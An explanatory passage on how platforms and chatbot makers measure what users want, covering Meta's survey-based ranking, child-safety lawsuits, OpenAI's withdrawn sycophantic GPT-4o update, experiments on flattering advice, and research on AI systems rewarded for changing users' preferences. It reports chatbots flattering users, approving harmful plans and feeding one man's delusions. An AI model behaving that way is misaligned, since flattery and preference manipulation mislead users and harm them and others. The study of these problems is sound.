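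Facebook's main ranking model already predicts how each person will respond to each video, such as whether she will like or share it. Meta trains a small additional model that uses these predictions, along with other information about the person and the video, to estimate the chance that she would answer yes. Because the predictions exist for every video the system considers, the small model can produce estimates even for videos that nobody has rated. Videos with high estimates get a modest boost, and those with low estimates move down.

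As a simplified example, suppose the survey answers lead to the formula

chance of yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where *z* = −1 + chance of finishing + 5 × chance of a like.

Suppose a user is 60 per cent likely to finish either of two videos of the same length, but 2 per cent likely to give the first a like and 20 per cent likely to give the second one. Then *z* is −0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second, which makes the estimated chances of a yes 43 and 65 per cent. The new score therefore favours the second video, although a ranking by minutes would treat the two alike.

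When Meta's previous rule of thumb identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a feed can give more weight to what people say without people using it less.

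The estimated answers still depend heavily on behaviour. If two videos get the same likes and viewing times, and the model has no other information to distinguish them, it will give them the same score even if people regret watching only one of them. This is Kleinberg's inversion problem again. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) makes the related criticism that most existing methods rely on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or data collected offline.

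One platform in Cunningham's workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. That may be enough to improve a feed on average, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular person wants a particular video. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better on some subjects than on others, so a formula that works for cat videos may not work as well for political ones.

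The wording of the question matters too. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and so many posts count as "worth your time" that the question hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube once offered answers that went up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting something controversial. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation, which would mean it had decided what to demote before it asked users.

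In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, were better than engagement or other survey questions at predicting whether people came back the next day. In a 14-day experiment, using the answers in the ranking raised both engagement and retention.

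This is a useful forecast but weaker evidence of what people would choose on reflection. Someone who scrolls every night and wishes she didn't can truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. A company that selects survey questions by how well they predict use will tend to choose questions about use.

### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, over passive scrolling and watching. The idea was reasonable, because writing to a friend takes more effort than tapping a button, and people in Cunningham's workshop generally found that active responses, such as long comments, were better signs that someone would keep using a platform.

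Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, then adjusted the score for how close the people were, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. Before those adjustments, a wedding photograph predicted to get 200 likes would score 200, while a post about immigration predicted to get 40 likes and ten long, furious comments would score 340.

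The weights stopped the ranking from treating every tap as equal, but they rewarded strong responses, whether friendly or hostile. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook's own analyses found posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's standards. In 2020 staff found that users were less likely to call the posts with the widest reach "good for the world", and more likely to call them bad for it. Several leaked analyses found low quality among highly engaging posts about politics and health.

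Facebook's users didn't become noticeably happier either. In one 2018 comparison, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent relative to the old one. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being after six months. It would be unfair to judge MSI on this alone, since few ranking changes move such broad measures by more than 0.05 standard deviations.

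Facebook revised the weights in stages. The Washington Post reported that Facebook had cut the value of an angry reaction to zero by the end of 2020. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they ranked political and health posts. These changes fit with the audit of Twitter, where users judged that the ranked feed did worst on politics.

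### Quality and the people who come back

Platforms also give each item a quality score that doesn't depend on who is looking at it. The score might come from human raters or from software that detects clickbait. To test these scores, Facebook removed some of them from the rankings of a random group of users. After a month, that group was seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users. After two years, it was less active overall.

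YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's. In both cases, the usual two-week test would have favoured the worse content.

The same happened with notifications. Facebook sent some users only a few, and at first they used the app less. The company kept the experiment going for a year, according to a post by its data scientists quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Their use gradually recovered, and by the end they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number of notifications.

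Instagram had been sending a certain type of notification to people who were likely to click on it, many of whom might have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) explains that the team switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make, and sent only those that would make a large difference. Instagram then sent far fewer of these notifications, with no decline in engagement.

These results support judging a ranking by whether people come back, as Bing did with sessions per user, and waiting long enough to find out. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms found at least one survey-based score that correlated with long-term retention, though other scores didn't. They know of no clear public evidence about this relationship. The workshop's participants had seen private data, but they also had an interest in believing that quality is good for business.

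Still, some people, like the students on TikTok, come back only because leaving is hard. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues targeted what people want on reflection more directly. They compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on the preferences people would ideally like to have. In an experiment with 6,488 participants, the ideal set got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and thought they had spent their time better. They were also willing to pay more for the service and said they were more likely to use it again. Saying this doesn't mean they would keep coming back for a year, and people may like the idea of a feed that reflects their ideals more than they like using one. But the experiment shows that a recommender can learn ideals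 as well as habits, and that the two lead to different recommendations.

### Telling the feed what to show

Users could also say what they wanted from the feed. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (October 2025) described a "Not Interested" button that Meta had added to help correct the algorithm's mistakes. YouTube published a guide to its viewer controls in March 2026. Three months later, it replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, with a heart, which removed one easy way to object.

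Experience with earlier controls suggests that few people will use new ones. Most platforms in Cunningham's workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users used any control other than following accounts. One platform had raised participation up to tenfold by making the controls easier to find. The few people who do use them provide useful information. When Facebook used dislikes and similar signals to rank posts, people's "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent and inflammatory viral posts fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

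Low use of a setting is weak evidence that people are content without it, because defaults matter here as much as they do for pensions. An internal Meta document from 2021, which later appeared in a court case, compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes. When the numbers were visible by default, only 0.72 per cent of people hid them. When they were hidden by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. About a third of users apparently followed whichever default they got. But the other 65 per cent turned the numbers back on, so the company had some reason to think most people wanted them.

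Even an explicit request, such as subscribing to a channel, can be a poor guide to what someone wants today. Beaupré estimates that subscribers click on a channel's recommended videos at most about 10 per cent of the time. He also describes a viewer who seemed to be missing a channel's new videos. According to the logs, YouTube had recommended them 19 times, but the viewer hadn't noticed, so it would have been wrong for a system to treat these as 19 refusals.

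### Misreading users or profiting from them

A feed can serve people badly because the company misunderstands what they would choose on reflection, or because it understands but earns more by maximising engagement. Better surveys and longer experiments help in the first case but do little in the second.

YouTube seems to have relied on clicks largely because it misunderstood what they measured. Once it understood, it gave up a fifth of its views in a day. The early results on notifications and tabloid videos were misleading in the same way. But in all of these cases, serving users better also helped the business, so they don't show what a company does when serving users better doesn't help the business.

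Changes that would make users better off but cost the company money help show whether it misread its users or put revenue first. Suppose the recipe team finds that turning off autoplay makes people happier with their evenings, lowers viewing by 8 per cent and has no effect on who comes back. A team that had only misread its users would turn it off, but a team paid by the minute of viewing might not, even with perfect information. The second team could also add survey answers to its ranking formula and still reject any change that lowered revenue, so a company's use of surveys doesn't show which kind of team it has.

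Lawyers for American states argued that Meta belonged in the second category. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, they relied heavily on Meta's internal research, which they said showed that the company understood the risks its designs posed to children. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that Meta's studies had found that young users had harmful experiences much more often than the company publicly acknowledged. Meta denied the states' allegations.

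A company can argue that people use what they value. YouTube inferred this in 2012, and Beaupré now says that YouTube recommends longer videos because people watching on televisions want them. That is plausible for television, but PPC Land points out that YouTube also designs the interface where people choose videos, and that outsiders can't separate the interface's influence from viewers' preferences. The argument is weakest for children, because it depends on people being the best judges of what is good for them.

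### The cases about children

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as KGM. She testified that she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that becoming addicted had made her mental health worse. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Her lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to the Associated Press's report, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). American law protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so the judge told jurors not to consider the content of the posts.

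Meta blamed KGM's difficult home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts. The judge refused requests for a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July and YouTube planned to do the same, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

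The verdict is a legal decision about one person. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, and nine of the twelve had to agree. Two consistently sided with the companies. The jury can be right about her even if these apps do little harm to most children, and its decision gives no estimate of how many others they have harmed. It is also weak evidence about adults, who were the participants in most of the experiments on leaving Facebook and changing feeds.

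In August Meta settled with a coalition of 51 attorneys general from American states and territories, midway through the second week of a federal trial. It will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
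- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., also under a parent's control
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay, and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies. PPC Land (2026) reports that the company has six months to make the product changes.

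Most of these terms change a default instead of adding another control for teenagers to find, which makes sense because people rarely change their settings. At the trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of promoting a feature called "Take a Break" although very few teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). But a limit that only a parent can lift follows the parent's judgement rather than the teenager's own reflective preference, even when a 17-year-old needs a third hour to organise a school play.

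The settlement also deals with competition. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block lengthens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Roughly 30 per cent of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube joining. A company that limits use on its own may lose teenagers to a rival, so even one that wanted to serve them better would have a reason to wait for the others.

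A second Los Angeles trial was due to test similar claims by two teenagers in November. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that TikTok and YouTube settled first, and that Meta settled with the second teenager after jury selection began, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), so the jury never gave a verdict.

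## The GPT-4o update that passed its user tests and was withdrawn

YouTube and Facebook added ratings to rankings that were already based on users' behaviour. Chatbot companies use ratings earlier, to shape what the chatbot writes. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that gave users' ratings more influence. People who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew it within days for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

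### How ratings train a chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. It trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has the model answer many prompts. A set of reward signals scores these answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

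People can't rate millions of answers, so companies usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what the ratings would be. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score *r* for each answer such that

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to quit her job and sell cakes. One answer is blunt about the risks, the other is flattering, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the flattering one. Its score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

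The company then trains the chatbot to score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, and the penalty has strength *k*, the best it can do is to flatter with odds of

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)<sup>1/k</sup> to 1.

With a *k* of 0.1, the odds of flattery are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot flatters 98 per cent of the time, even though only 60 per cent of people preferred it. The 40 per cent who preferred the blunt answer hardly ever get it.

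Whether the cakes would sell doesn't affect this calculation. The reward model predicts whether people will like an answer, and training treats a liked answer as a good one. That is reasonable when users can check an answer before rating it, for example by trying a formula in a spreadsheet. But the cake seller presses the thumbs-up button straight away, and she may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

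### What happened in April

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and recent information. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

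Changes that seem harmless when tested separately can make a model favour flattery when combined. Suppose a frank answer normally scores 5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 2 points. A team that tests each change separately will find the frank answer still 3 points ahead, but with all three changes it will be 1 point behind.

Before the launch, the model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the update. Expert testers on the staff also spent time using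 the model, which the company calls a vibe check. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

OpenAI decided to launch the update, which had good test results, despite a few people's unfavourable impressions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

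OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call", but it wasn't a foolish one. The newsletter Interconnects AI, commenting on the episode, remarks that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky, and Microsoft's record with its own developers' ideas suggests that it often is. However, OpenAI's testers were judging whether the model's answers were any good, whereas the Amazon executive who forbade work on recommendations was predicting what shoppers would do. An experiment could prove him wrong, but an A/B test that showed users liked the model's answers couldn't settle whether they were good, particularly when OpenAI's written principles already ruled out sycophancy.

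The test is also weaker evidence than it seems that users like flattery, because they were trying the whole update. They may have liked the better memory or the fresher information and put up with the compliments. To find out, OpenAI would have had to compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its longer account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But how often people came back, the measure Bing learned to use, might have favoured the update too. In November 2025 the New York Times reported, citing employees, that users who tried the update in the test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives return rates.

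OpenAI's new launch rules rely less on users' reactions. The company said it would treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers comment on some early versions. These changes are sensible, though they give a few employees more say over what counts as a good answer for hundreds of millions of people.

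Restoring the old version didn't remove the underlying problem. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, which the New York Times had dated to May 2025, after the rollback. For nearly a month, ChatGPT's messages encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's transcripts with his permission.

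When Brooks realised what had happened, he reported it to OpenAI's support team. One reply encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". But he had no reason to do that while he believed the messages, and by the time he stopped believing them he had already been through the ordeal. His case is extreme, and one case can't show how often such things happen. It does show that a rating button can be a very poor way to detect false answers that the user believes.

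### Advice that people like and advice that helps them

To find out whether people like sycophantic advice that is bad for them, researchers have to measure how much people like the advice and how it affects them in the same experiment. The best-known attempt is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with those writers 51 per cent of the time.

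That second figure is less striking when compared with chance. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have scored about 50 per cent. The replies to statements about harmful behaviour are more worrying, because the models could give any answer. In one such statement, a person proposed copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Of the replies that clearly took a position on statements like this, 47 per cent approved.

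Three experiments then tested how sycophantic advice affects people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute. Some read a reply that took their side, and the others read one that said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

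The table shows the estimated effect of getting the sycophantic reply instead of the critical one. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, or from 0 to 7 for trust.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
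| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

So people preferred the adviser that made them less willing to apologise. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic advice. A warm, informal style made no difference to people's judgement of the dispute. Nor did it matter whether they thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

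Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, which may explain how they could like bad advice without wanting it. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she was right to leave her sister off a guest list. She believes the chatbot would side with her 90 per cent of the time if she was right, but only 20 per cent if she was wrong. If it sides with her, she should become 82 per cent sure that she was right (0.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.82). But if it actually sides with people 80 per cent of the time when they are wrong, she should be only 53 per cent sure (0.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.53), barely more than before she asked.

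She may sincerely want honest advice and rate the chatbot highly because she thinks she got it. Like Bernheim's woman with the yellow box, she is acting on a false belief, so a blocker or a plan made in advance wouldn't help. Consistent with this explanation, Cheng and colleagues found in their second experiment that sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

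The results have two limitations. The researchers compared the sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, which they told to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral version, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the experiments don't measure how much harm a sycophantic chatbot does compared with an ordinary one, or with no advice at all. In the third experiment, the researchers also deliberately asked about conflicts in which it was unclear who was right, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

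Other experiments suggest that people dislike opposition more than they like flattery. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants' average trust rating was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced their views, and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Only the opposing chatbot scored clearly lower than the others. People can also have good reasons to dislike being challenged. In *Polite But Boring* (2026), one participant said that a chatbot's disapproving reply had left her feeling shamed and that she would probably not eat after reading it.

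*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of respect. An objective chatbot averaged 3.66 and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47, but the model's ordinary version did about as well as the sycophantic ones. People exchanged about as many messages with each version, if anything slightly more with the objective one (3.57 against 3.28). A company choosing between these two would therefore pick the sycophantic one if it went by ratings, but would have no reason to if it went by message counts.

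Asking people to choose between chatbots avoids some of the problems with ratings. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. Most (54.6 per cent) picked the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

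This makes it harder to call their choice a mistake, since many of them seem to have wanted company more than advice. A single default would also hide the fact that 45.4 per cent of people preferred one of the other two.

### Whether people want more flattery than they get

The strongest evidence against the gloomy view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 kinds, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or what to forecast for the stock market. Each participant said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then made the decision.

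The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 per cent expected them to move further apart, which is what should have happened if people simply absorbed the chatbot's bias. For decisions with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The likely reason is that the chatbot mentioned things people hadn't thought of, even though it presented them one-sidedly.

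Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, which raised the gap from 29 points to 59. The benefit disappeared, though people ended up no further apart than those who hadn't chatted at all. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

This contradicts Cheng's experiments less directly than it appears to. Few people have much of their self-image at stake in a stock-market forecast, whereas someone who has fallen out with a friend may badly want to hear that it wasn't her fault. Cheng and colleagues also compared agreement with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreement with stronger agreement. People could easily prefer ordinary agreement to both alternatives. If so, liking rises with agreeableness up to a point and then falls, much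 as the gain from tempting content did in Kleinberg's model. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be close to the level of agreeableness that users like best.

If they are right, competition for users should discourage companies from making chatbots much more sycophantic, but it won't necessarily lead them to make chatbots less so. The level of agreement people like best could still be higher than the level that helps them most. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no version less sycophantic than the ordinary one.

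In the broadest recent comparison of models, the same researchers sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Newer models showed no clear trend towards greater sycophancy. So, as of May 2026, competition had not made sycophancy steadily worse, but OpenAI's embarrassment had not ended it either. The comparison covers only first replies, whereas Brooks's trouble built up over weeks of conversation.

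### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new model, GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. When it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months and many had tried its replacement, so their objections deserve more weight than a thumbs-up. If a builder should follow what people want on reflection, perhaps OpenAI should have kept the model.

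The GPT-4o they were asking for wasn't the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, over three months earlier, but it was agreeable too. Cheng and colleagues took the sycophantic replies for their first two experiments from a November 2024 version, which predates the April update. Some people valued GPT-4o's agreeableness. A participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, likened a less sycophantic chatbot to GPT-5, which the participant thought was "more like a scientist", and called GPT-4o friendlier.

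*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected people's posts about ChatGPT's flattery. One post discussed an article about a woman going through a divorce who found ChatGPT helpful as a therapist, although it only flattered her and never challenged her. The poster thought this was exactly what the woman needed. Other users lost their motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence had rested on flattery. Both groups had liked flattering answers, but the second group liked them only because they believed the praise was sincere. Someone who wants comfort and knows she is getting it hasn't made that mistake.

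Users may also have protested because they were attached to a familiar model, and such attachment is the main concern with AI companions. Like the students with their mugs, they may have valued GPT-4o more because they already had it, and in August they lost it suddenly. But attachment can be a good reason to keep something. If a company closed a café that people were attached to, it would be wrong to tell them that the coffee was better elsewhere.

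Or the protesters may have been a small minority. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Conlon and Schwardmann say ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the same share applied to all of them, about 900,000 people would have lost a model they were using.

The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people would have preferred GPT-4o. Only paying customers could choose it, and they had to select it in place of the default. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. The volume of complaints isn't a reliable count either, because people who are content with a new model don't usually campaign for it.

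OpenAI could better measure which model users prefer by giving a random sample of all its users, free and paying, two weeks with each model and then requiring them to choose. It could also show GPT-4o's supporters pairs of answers without saying which model wrote them, to test whether they like its answers or are attached to its name. If they picked GPT-4o's answers no more often than chance, they would be attached to something other than the answers, such as a long history of conversations with the model.

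Those who still picked GPT-4o's answers could then see how often each model had taken their side in disputes where independent readers thought they were wrong. If most of them changed their minds, their original preference was based on a false belief about GPT-4o. If they didn't, it would be hard to deny that they had a considered preference for it. OpenAI could also pay some of them to give up GPT-4o for a month, as researchers did with Facebook, and see how far the price they asked for giving it up fell afterwards. A large fall would suggest that the original price partly reflected habit or a wrong forecast of how much they would miss it.

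If 2 per cent of all users passed all of these tests, that would be a poor reason to make GPT-4o the default but a good reason to keep it as an option for them. OpenAI planned something similar after the April update, when it intended to let people choose between several personalities. Still, no test of users' preferences could measure the harm to other people. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel and decides not to apologise, part of the harm falls on the other person, who may never have used the chatbot.

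## AI companions and preferences that change with use

The tests suggested for GPT-4o's supporters assume that each supporter has a settled preference that only needs to be discovered. But some may have come to want GPT-4o by using it. Suppose that in January a woman would rather see her friends than talk to a chatbot. She talks to one every night anyway, and by June she prefers the chatbot. Her choices in June don't show what she wanted in January. They are also poor evidence that the chatbot has been good for her, because using it helped produce those choices. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

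If the woman foresaw the change, as Becker and Murphy's addict does, a single lifelong goal could still explain her behaviour. If she didn't, her behaviour reveals one preference in January and a different one in June.

The problem is most pressing for AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants. The Harvard podcast *When lonely hearts turn to AI* cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults used chatbots of some kind for personal, emotional or social purposes.

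### Wanting what is within reach

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's taste has adjusted, without his noticing, to what he can get, whereas some people deliberately train themselves to want less. Anyone who goes by the fox's preferences will conclude that he loses nothing by going without grapes. Elster thought this a serious problem for theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants.

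A lonely man who has given up on making friends may sincerely prefer a companion app to human company. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia news article, quotes a user who makes up stories with chatbots for lack of romantic options in real life. Such a person might not choose the app if he had more options, but taking it away would not give him more friends.

Companions can also change people who had plenty of options, like the woman with friends. To say whether she is better off, we have to decide whether to go by her preferences in January or in June. In January the chatbot hadn't influenced her, but she also didn't know what talking to it every night would be like. Always siding with the earlier self would mean rejecting every change of mind that comes from experience. By June she knows what it is like, but she may have lost interest in what she gave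 up for it. We could instead use an outside standard, such as how many close friends she has. But somebody has to choose that standard, and it may reflect only an outsider's taste, as it does when the designer removes cake videos.

### A reward for changing the user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training a system to satisfy people can reward it for changing them. In the paper's example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one scores +100. Suppose leaving him alone always scores 0 and the system has ten chances to show him one.

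| Whose preferences supply the scores | Total for showing him conspiracy theories ten times |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is each time | +800 |
| Bob as he ends up | +1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are closest to the middle row, since each click reflects what the person wants when he clicks. Bob's conversion can happen without anyone at the company planning it, because training reinforces whatever increases engagement.

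Converting him produces a net gain only from the third time onwards, because after two the total is back to 0. A system trained only on his next click would therefore not convert him. So judging a product over a longer period can expose clickbait, but it also leaves more time to gain from changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

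We can't tell from the scores whether the change was bad for Bob, either. Suppose an app gets him to go running instead, and he hates the first run and loves the next nine. The scores would be the same, yet most people would be glad the app got him started.

Going by a person's starting preferences can also end badly. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but hates the life once he has it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him however unhappy he became. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for dealing with changing preferences, and find that each one either allows influence that people may object to or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. This rule would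 have protected Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also have stopped the app from getting him to run.

### Asking at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a whole course of interaction by what the person thinks of it afterwards. If *τ* is everything that happened and *θ*<sub>T</sub> is the person's preferences at the end, a system is acceptable only if

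*D*(*τ*; *θ*<sub>T</sub>) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* measures how much she would rather things had gone differently and *ε* is the most regret allowed.

A companion company could apply this by asking the woman in June about the past six months, instead of each night about that night's conversation. Her answer could then take account of the sleep she lost and the friends she stopped calling. But Bob would pass this test with no regret. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, since it can win users' approval by changing their preferences.

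Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on influence. They compare a person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as not using the system, and cap the total difference over time. Suppose women like her would want to spend 80 per cent of their free evenings with friends if they never used the app, and the app lowers this by 5 points a month. The gaps in the first five months are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points. They total 50 after four months and 75 after five, so they would exceed a cap of 60 in the fifth month. The company could estimate these gaps by giving the app to a random half of the people who ask for it.

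The cap limits how much a system can produce its own approval, so the two requirements work better together than either does alone. But under the cap, Bob's running counts against an app as much as his conspiracy theories do. Kanwal and Tran add that a system shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which separates the conspiracy theories from the running. This doesn't help with the woman, though, because she may know exactly what a chatbot is and have come to prefer it anyway.

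### Relief that wears off

AI companions seem to comfort people. Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, says on the Harvard podcast that people felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot than before. This happened throughout a week of use, and the effect was largest for the loneliest people, but it had worn off by the next day. The 314 participants talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

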